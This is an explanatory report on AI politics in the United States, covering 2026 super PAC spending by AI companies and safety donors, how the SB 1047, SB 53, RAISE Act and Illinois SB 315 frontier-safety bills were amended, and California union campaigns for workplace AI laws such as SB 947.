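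Another version of the charge is that regulation gives Anthropic an advantage over rivals of its own size. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one costs it less than it costs a company that has to start from nothing. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some lawmakers suspect a power grab. It also quotes James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, who told the New York Post about regulation in general that "it hinders your competitors". Revenue thresholds don't address this version, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are all above them. But writing and publishing a framework costs very little compared with what these companies spend on computing, so the competitive advantage is probably small. The charge would be much stronger against a rule that delayed releases.

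### The super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Before the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center wants stricter campaign-finance law and treats this as one industry buying influence. But its total includes Anthropic's money, so much of it went to groups that opposed each other.

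Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and has one arm for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks election filings, counts $80.8 million raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Ron Conway gave $500,000. OpenAI says that it is staying out of the midterms and that the Brockmans give as individuals.

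The network itself announced a higher total in April, saying that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference is presumably money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

The network's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Campaign Legal Center had already complained to the Federal Election Commission in May. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) makes the still unproven allegation that Think Big and American Mission used shell companies to conceal their spending.

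The rival network, Public First, has a nonprofit parent called Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to opponents of regulation, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections. The gifts can still increase election spending, because a group that pays for its other work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

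By 1 December 2026 the safety network's Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million on races (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and its Republican arm $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future, the industry's main network, at $37.6 million, so the two safety arms together spent about 70 cents for every dollar it spent.

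Meta focuses mostly on state elections. It committed $65 million to four super PACs, two of them new, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. It began by backing Republicans in Texas, where it is building three data centres, and by funding legislative races in Illinois. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Most of the $65 million seems to have remained unspent at least until the summer. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker and so a weak source, had found only $1.9 million in spending by late June.

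Advertisements from these groups don't always mention AI. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the RAISE Act, says Fairshake borrows whatever attacks have worked best for other groups and hides its own goals. Some ads did address AI. Building the Future, a late addition to the Leading the Future network, ran ads from mid-October for candidates who favour data centres. Public First Action spent about $100,000 on an ad praising Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, who had written in a candidate survey that government oversight of AI was essential.

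### The Bores primary

The two networks backed opposite sides in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had picked Bores as its first named target because of the RAISE Act and spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million to support him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts total spending for Bores by all the pro-safety super PACs at $19 million.

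Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher was the favourite and also had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, so it would be a mistake to credit Leading the Future with the result. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. After winning, he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. Leading the Future had helped to beat Bores without getting a friendlier candidate, and Public First had spent almost twice as much or more and lost.

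The donors may have meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them that they will be attacked if they regulate without consulting the industry or, when the money comes from the other side, that they will get help if they lead on safety. State legislators who watched Bores got a mixed signal, because his bill brought him $8 million in attacks and at least $15 million in support, a sum few state assemblymen could otherwise expect.

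### The midterms

After the primary, the AI groups mostly avoided close contests. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs.

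The biggest exception was the $4.8 million that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, and that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The month before, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

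*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks at crypto and AI super PACs together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, and most of that money presumably came from crypto.

These results don't show that AI money hurts a candidate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans in close races would have struggled with or without a super PAC's help. The wins don't show that the money helps, either. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, and a super PAC that gives $100,000 to each of forty safe incumbents can claim forty victories without changing any result. The spending may still have bought some goodwill with members who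 will vote on federal AI law, but nobody can measure that until they vote.

### Who pays the safety groups

Safety donors deserve the same scrutiny as the companies. Three organisations co-sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode; and Economic Security Project Action. The last group's California affiliate, Economic Security California Action, later sponsored SB 53 with Encode and the Secure AI Project. US law generally lets nonprofits like these keep their donors private, so the public record of their funding is mostly what funders choose to disclose.

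The Center for AI Safety is the clearest case of a safety group funded by technology money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it more than $5 million in 2022. The foundation's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, helped found the Economic Security Project. In 2025 OpenAI, which was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode to find out whether he was funding it. Encode said he had not funded it.

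Groups that back the same bill may have different aims. Astral Codex Ten describes Economic Security Project Action as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics, and supposes that someone made a deal to combine its wishes with the safety groups' in one bill. If so, SB 1047 was already a product of logrolling before any union endorsed it.

Critics of SB 1047 also accused Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he held equity in an AI company. He gave up the stake, worth about $20 million according to Astral Codex Ten, which takes this as proof that he is incorruptible. Giving up the stake removed that financial motive, but he was also advising Musk's xAI on safety, and xAI supported the bill.

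The best-documented complaint about the safety side is that some of its election money comes from undisclosed donors. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs from donors whom the nonprofit Public First Action would not name, and found this ironic in a group whose top stated priority is transparency. The sums had grown by the end of September, when the network's two party arms had raised about $29 million, about 80 per cent of it from the nonprofit. Leading the Future, by contrast, names the donors to its main super PAC, although its own nonprofit does not name its donors.

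Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave the network $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Other donors work for the industry. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million from Anthropic staff to the network's lead committee, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also mentions critics who say Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit its business. Employees with shares in Anthropic could profit from its success, but they may also sincerely fear the technology they build, and the filings don't show which motive led them to give.

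### What unions spend

Federal lobbying reports don't show how much a union or company spends on AI, and unions' annual filings with the Department of Labor cover politics and lobbying in general. Nobody can therefore calculate a reliable ratio of union to industry spending on AI.

The spending gap may not matter much in a state capital. A large union could match the American Innovators Network's New York budget from ordinary dues, and it already employs lobbyists. It would find it much harder to justify spending $15 million on one House primary because of AI. The unions' visible contribution to frontier bills has been public support. Labour groups endorsed the RAISE Act, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in favour of SB 1047.

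Safety donors can pay for a House campaign but have few voters of their own. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, although it had risen in importance faster than any other issue. Jobs are easier to campaign on, and Lasher listed them alongside children and the environment in his victory speech.

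## How four frontier-safety bills were fought over and rewritten

Between 2024 and 2026, legislatures in three US states passed four bills aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, California's SB 1047. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Lawmakers cut the California and New York bills heavily, while Illinois kept an audit requirement that California had dropped.

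| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, before the September 2025 cuts | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As passed, over $100 million spent on computing; as signed, over $500 million in yearly revenue |
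| Main duty | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each model | Safety framework |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None as signed |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
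| Whistleblower cover | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors, in an earlier print |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | As passed, $10 million, then $30 million; as signed, $1 million for a first violation |

SB 1047's penalties applied once a model had done harm or posed an imminent threat, and they rose with the cost of training the model. For a $100 million model, the least expensive the bill covered, they could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any after that. New York's legislature later chose the same amounts. For a $1 billion model, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

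### The opposition to SB 1047

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or some comparable harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release it. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to identify customers who might be training such a model.

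Three Senate committees approved SB 1047 with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. The official analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) list 41 supporters in April, mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms, and nine opponents, all trade associations.

By the end of August the bill had 43 supporters and about 160 opponents. Most of the new opponents were start-ups, but they also included Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group that supported the bill, blamed venture-capital firms for activating a network of AI companies (Pluribus News, *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*). The list fits his explanation, since few of these start-ups were likely to spend $100 million on training a model.

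Google, OpenAI and Meta are not listed among the registered opponents, and Anthropic is not listed among the registered supporters, although these companies had the most at stake. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce is listed as both a supporter and an opponent.

The only union on the final list is the District Council of Iron Workers, which had been on it since April, though the bill's sponsors also counted the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the United Food and Commercial Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters. SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups wrote to Newsom in September, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). The legislature had already finished with the bill, so SAG-AFTRA's letter could only have influenced his decision whether to sign it. More than 120 actors and producers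 signed a separate letter, reported in the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

### How the Assembly rewrote SB 1047

The first Assembly amendments mostly made the bill stricter. In June, the privacy committee removed an exemption that had let developers avoid most duties by determining that a model would not be dangerous. It also added yearly audits starting in 2028 and let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, update the computing threshold. Wiener accepted these changes.

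In July, the Assembly Judiciary Committee widened SB 1047's whistleblower protections. The amended bill covered employees who reported an unreasonable risk of catastrophe even if their employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The committee's staff cited an open letter, published a month earlier, in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies said that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them. This is the clearest case in the bill's history of a group asking for a stronger provision and getting it, and the group was made up of AI researchers and engineers rather than a union.

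Opponents' most serious technical objection concerned models that other people modify. Under the June version, responsibility for a modified model passed from the original developer to whoever modified it only if the modification used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost a third of the computing needed to bring a new model under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis broadly favourable to the bill, pointed out that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after additional training on only 50 to 100 examples. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so many possible changes. This problem was worst for companies that publish their models for anyone to modify.

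Amendments in August made the bill much weaker. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. They would send the Attorney General a statement of compliance instead of certifying compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but kept a board with a smaller role. One change made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

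Pluribus News attributes Wiener's amendments to "industry feedback". After they were made, Anthropic wrote to Newsom, calling the bill "substantially improved". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had complained about potential criminal liability, which may explain why the perjury clause was removed. There was also a budgetary reason to drop the Division, since state officials had estimated that it and the board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and California faced a deficit in the tens of billions. The record links the August changes to industry in general, and to Anthropic more closely than to any other company, but does not show who secured each change.

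The evidence is better for another California bill from the same summer, which would have fined social media companies for harming children. The Senate Appropriations Committee reduced the fines and made the law harder to trigger. Pluribus News reports that these amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, then withdrew it.

The amendments to SB 1047 won over Anthropic but not the trade associations. The Chamber of Commerce said the bill still made AI business too risky, and the Chamber of Progress called the harms it addressed "speculative fiction". The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16. The Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Although Wiener had given up a good deal of the bill, the votes against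 it in the Senate rose from one to nine.

### The veto and the expert group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

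The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had similarly complained in August that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk applications. The resemblance suggests that the coalition may have influenced Newsom, but the objection was common and he could have heard it from many people. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

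Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, published in June 2025, favoured openness about risks and safety practices, and compared the AI industry with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer. It also recommended incident reporting, independent evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers.

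The group did not settle the argument over which developers to cover. It warned against thresholds based on company size because a small company could build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example. It thought no single measure was adequate, and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a measure that stopped working.

### SB 53: audits in July, none in September

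SB 53 began as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, after the working group reported, Wiener added the safety provisions. Developers would have to publish how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risks, but the state would set no standard for how well they did it. Unlike SB 1047, the bill didn't forbid releasing a dangerous model.

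That same month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added audits to the bill, according to *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the 16 July hearing. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would start only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also added the $100 million revenue threshold, to spare smaller start-ups. It approved the bill 10 to 0.

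Amendments published in early September removed the audits less than two months after the committee had added them. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists the cuts and explains them only as a response to "opposition concerns". The staff noted that removing the audits went against the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

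Other cuts narrowed the definitions. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the September version requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, which may be too late to prevent much harm. The July definition of catastrophic risk included cyberattacks that a model assisted in, but the September definition includes only those a model carried out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that used a frontier model to plan and direct a billion-dollar attack might fall outside this part of the law.

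A few changes made the bill stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Large developers now had to comply with their own frameworks as well as publish them. They also had to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any risk assessments for models they used internally, although the public would no longer see those assessments.

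### Who asked for the cuts to SB 53

The staff did not say which opponents wanted which cuts, so the best available evidence is the letters they quoted. The Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter thanking Wiener for reducing the detail required in safety frameworks, which makes them a likely source of that change. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry, and the removal of protection for contractors partly met that objection.

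The higher revenue threshold probably did not come from them. They argued against any such threshold, citing the working group's point about DeepSeek, and wanted the law to cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size. Smaller AI companies and their investors had more to gain from a higher threshold, though the record doesn't show that they asked for it. Anthropic, which is large enough to be covered, praised the exemptions for smaller companies. Neither letter, as quoted, mentions audits, which had already been dropped from the bill.

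The three associations still opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If the September cuts were meant to satisfy the associations, they failed. But Wiener also needed the signature of the governor, who had vetoed his previous bill, and a weaker bill was more likely to get it.

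Opponents had outnumbered supporters on SB 1047, but for SB 53 the list of opponents shrank to nine, against 56 entries in support. Three of those 56 were Encode under different names. The start-ups that had opposed SB 1047 were no longer on the list. The revenue threshold does not fully explain their absence, because SB 1047 would have exempted nearly all of them too. SB 53 also gave them less to fear, since it had no shutdown requirement or release ban, and venture-capital firms may not have organised them again.

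The new supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California. The Iron Workers supported the bill again, but SAG-AFTRA is not on the list. Several children's groups joined them, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. After the bill passed, another coalition urged Newsom to sign it, arguing that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*.

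Anthropic's letter contains the best argument for SB 53 and a reason to doubt how much it achieved. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, which suggests that the law changed little at first. But Anthropic also argued that competition would give companies growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a legal duty would stop them. If so, SB 53 could matter much more in a few years than it did when Newsom signed it. This depends on someone noticing when a company breaks its own rules, which the audits would have made more likely. Outside testers are also well placed to notice, but as contractors they lost their protection.

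### New York: a California law with a shorter deadline

The RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores and Gounardes, passed both houses of New York's legislature before California had finished with SB 53. The California committee compared the two bills in September 2025 and found that both required safety frameworks and incident reports and defined the risks in similar ways. RAISE set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and its fines were ten times as high for a first violation and thirty times as high for later ones. SB 53 was more demanding in a few places. Unlike RAISE, it required a report on each released model and made a state department recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

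Trade associations pressed Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, while a group of parents wrote to her in support of it. She signed it on condition of a rewrite. Under the rewritten act, from January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

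The revenue threshold and the fine are the same as those in SB 53. Both figures date from the cuts that Wiener had accepted in Sacramento three months earlier, so companies that opposed RAISE benefited from concessions that opponents had won in California. They did not get the veto they had asked for, but the maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90 per cent. The matching figures are good evidence that Hochul took her terms from SB 53, but they don't show who persuaded her to, and she may have wanted consistent rules for companies that operate in both states. New York kept its shorter deadline, which could matter a great deal if a stolen model is already in use.

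Labour groups endorsed the RAISE Act, but New York has no equivalent of California's committee lists, which show different groups' positions together, and its lobbying register doesn't record positions.

### Illinois: the audits return

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and trade associations opposed it. It resembles the California and New York laws, but the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before the audits that California abandoned would have started.

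OpenAI supported SB 315 after opposing SB 1047, which also required audits. But SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set penalties that grew with the cost of training. A company could reasonably accept audits and still object to those provisions. OpenAI's disagreement with the trade associations is a reason not to treat their letters as a guide to what each AI company wants, since an association speaks for many members, most of which will never train a frontier model.

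The votes in Illinois are good evidence that a legislature would pass an audit requirement, but weaker evidence that California could have kept its own. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so Illinois lawmakers had less local business to lose. Newsom had also praised California's AI industry at length in his veto message.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known supporters of SB 315, and there is no clear sign that unions played a part. The House passed it with no votes against, so the bill did not need union support there.

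The audits could also help people outside Illinois. The largest developers sell the same models across the country and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state. If an auditor in Illinois finds that a developer has ignored its own safeguards, the developer will probably have to fix the problem everywhere.

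## Union campaigns for workplace AI laws

Unions played a small part in the fights over frontier bills but have put far more work into bills on how employers use AI, many of which they sponsor. Unions want employers to warn workers about AI-related layoffs, monitor them less, and have a person check software decisions about them. In some occupations, they want to ban employers from replacing people with AI. A contract can provide the same protections for union members, but a law also covers employers without a union.

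The most successful campaigner so far is the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (2026) in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. Its main bill became law after two years and one veto.

### SB 7 and the veto

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" of 2025, would have required California employers to tell workers and job applicants that they used an automated decision system. California law defines these systems as programs that use statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. The bill would also have barred employers from firing or disciplining anyone based solely on a system's output, and from using customer ratings as a system's main input.

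The federation argued that employers already let software make these decisions. It cited a survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 12 per cent let it decide without any human input. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the successor bill, retells the case of a worker named Diallo. His entry pass stopped working, his employer's computers locked him out, and the company had him escorted from the building. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to discover that a previous manager, who had been laid off, had never renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system.

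Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He criticized its "unfocused notification requirements", which would apply to even the most innocuous tools, and he thought customer ratings could be a valuable way to reward good workers. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding another law. The state Chamber of Commerce thanked him for hearing "a broad, diverse coalition" (CalChamber, 2025).

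### What the unions gave up to get SB 947

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947. He left out SB 7's advance notices and its rules on job applicants, but the version that reached its first committee was stricter than SB 7 in other ways. SB 7 had required a human check only when an employer relied primarily on a system's output, whereas SB 947 required one whenever a system assisted in the decision. McNerney also restored a complete ban on predicting workers' behaviour, which an Assembly committee had cut from SB 7, and kept the limit on customer ratings that Newsom had specifically criticised.

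Most of this had been cut by the time Newsom signed the bill, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

| | SB 947 in March 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| When a person must check a firing or disciplinary decision | Whenever a system assists in it | When the employer relies primarily on a system |
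| What the check involves | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned | Banned only as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |
| Using personal data to set pay | Restricted | No limit |
| Customer ratings | Never the only or main input for decisions about workers | No limit |
| What workers can ask to see | A year of their data, the product's name and any impact assessments | A description of their data |
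| Who can enforce it | Labor Commissioner, prosecutors and workers themselves | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors |

By the time it voted in May, the Senate had limited the human check to decisions that rely primarily on a system. In mid-June, McNerney gave up workers' right to sue, the limit on pay-setting and the limit on customer ratings. On 21 August, he gave up the protection for contractors, most of the ban on predictions and the right to a copy of the data, and delayed the law's start until July 2027.

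A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce had objected to nearly all of these provisions in April. It wanted the human check limited to decisions that relied primarily on a system, and contractors and private lawsuits taken out of the bill. It also opposed the disclosure rules, the ban on predictions and the limit on customer ratings. McNerney later removed or narrowed every provision the coalition had opposed. Because the amendments matched earlier, dated requests, the evidence of business influence is better here than for most of the cuts to SB 53.

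The coalition had help from Uber and Lyft, which also wanted contractors out of the bill because another new law already let their drivers unionise and bargain over "deactivation", the companies' word for cutting a driver off from the app. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the removal of the customer-ratings clause as a direct response to Newsom's veto message. McNerney may also have put some of the stricter provisions into the March version so he could concede them later.

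The cuts don't seem to have won any votes in the Senate. The Senate passed SB 947 by 29 to 9 in May, when the bill still covered contractors and allowed private lawsuits, and approved the final version by 28 to 10 on 31 August. The Assembly had passed it by 53 to 14 the day before, one vote short of a veto-proof majority. McNerney was therefore probably after Newsom's signature, which he got on 30 September. The Chamber's coalition opposed the bill to the end.

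Some amendments strengthened the bill. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee narrowed an exemption for companies that supply the federal government to cover only aircraft development and work on defence, space or national security. In August, McNerney added a rule that once the state shows an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law.

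### What SB 947 requires

SB 947 is a human-decision rule, meaning that a person must make or confirm a given decision. Suppose a warehouse's software scores its packers and recommends firing one of them. The warehouse can't fire her on the score alone. If the score is the main reason, someone must check it against other evidence, such as her supervisor's evaluations or the packing records behind the score. If the checker finds the score wrong or can't corroborate it, the warehouse can't use it. If the warehouse fires her, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person confirmed the result. She can then ask for a description of the data about her.

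The check could be a formality, because a manager who compares a low productivity score with the records that produced it will usually find that they agree. SB 947 also doesn't stop the warehouse from replacing all its packers with robots, as long as managers make that decision themselves.

Several of the supporters' examples fall outside the final law. The federation had described Amazon delivery drivers whose app fires them for late deliveries, but those drivers are independent contractors, whom the law does not cover. Nor does it help the nurses the federation described, whose pay an app sets by algorithm, because the limit on pay-setting was removed. Even Diallo might not have benefited, because the law's definition of an automated decision system excludes databases, and his employer's computers seem to have acted on an expired record rather than a score.

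Enforcement depends on the state because workers can't sue. The penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. In August, the Labor Commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating another 285 cases would cost about $5.1 million, or nearly $18,000 each. The office assumed the bill would cover contractors, which it no longer does, so there should be fewer complaints. Even so, the office seems unlikely to investigate more than a small share of them.

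SB 947 also gives unions bargaining leverage. It doesn't apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and offers workers other protection from algorithmic management, so an employer with a union can negotiate an exemption, and the union can ask for something in return. Cities and counties objected that this could force public hospitals to negotiate over systems they need for patient care.

### Who took sides on SB 947

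In June, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) listed 31 supporters, most of them unions. They included unions of nurses, teachers, firefighters, musicians and the state's building trades workers. The main non-union supporters were privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The federation sponsored the bill, and its announcement also names the Teamsters, best known for representing truck drivers, as a co-sponsor.

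About 50 organisations opposed SB 947. The list included grocers, hospitals, winegrape growers, cinemas, self-storage companies, school administrators, counties and the League of California Cities. It also included two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, but no frontier developer. The bill had far more opponents than SB 53 because it regulates every employer in the state, although it requires much less of each one.

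### The rest of the 2026 package

Newsom signed several other union bills in September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called them "the strongest AI guardrails anywhere in the country". Some had been much stronger when introduced.

SB 951 originally would have required employers to give workers at least 90 days' written notice before technology displaced them. The signed version requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they already give before mass layoffs. It also requires the state's employment department to study AI's effects on hiring and the workforce.

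Two bills limit surveillance. In 2025, AB 1331 would have kept employers from monitoring workers in off-duty areas, including their homes and cars, but the version Newsom signed bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 1883 stops employers from using AI surveillance to detect or predict workers' emotions or to collect data from their nervous systems.

Two other bills protect teaching jobs directly. SB 928, which the California Faculty Association sponsored, prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI. AB 2148, from the California Federation of Teachers, requires public school employees and contractors to be people. An earlier version of AB 2148 would also have protected school staff who refused to use educational technology, but legislators removed that protection.

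AB 1609, a bill from the Communications Workers of America, requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request. Businesses can still use chatbots for customers who don't ask, so the number of jobs the bill protects depends largely on how much customers dislike chatbots. The nurses' union also won AB 1979, which covers clinical decisions.

The two most ambitious bills on private workplaces died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. AB 1898 would have required employers to give workers an updated list each year of the AI tools in use and their effects on jobs. AB 2027 would have stopped employers and their suppliers from using workers' data to train AI that could replace those workers. A call centre, for example, could not have used recordings of its staff to train a chatbot to do their jobs.

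### Actors and truck drivers

Performers had won protection two years earlier. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, helped draft three California bills on AI in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*. One of them, AB 2602, passed the Senate by 37 to 1, and Newsom signed it that September. It restricts the use of digital replicas, which are AI versions of a performer's voice or likeness. The restriction applies when the replica does work the performer could have done in person, the contract doesn't specify how the employer will use the replica, and the performer had no lawyer or union when agreeing to the deal. Newsom also signed AB 1836, which requires consent from a dead performer's estate to use a replica of the performer.

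Under these consent rules, a studio can still replace an actor with a replica if the actor agrees to a clear contract and gets paid. Actors had more leverage than most workers because they could also strike. AI had been a major issue in the Hollywood strikes of 2023, and video-game performers were on strike over it when AB 2602 passed.

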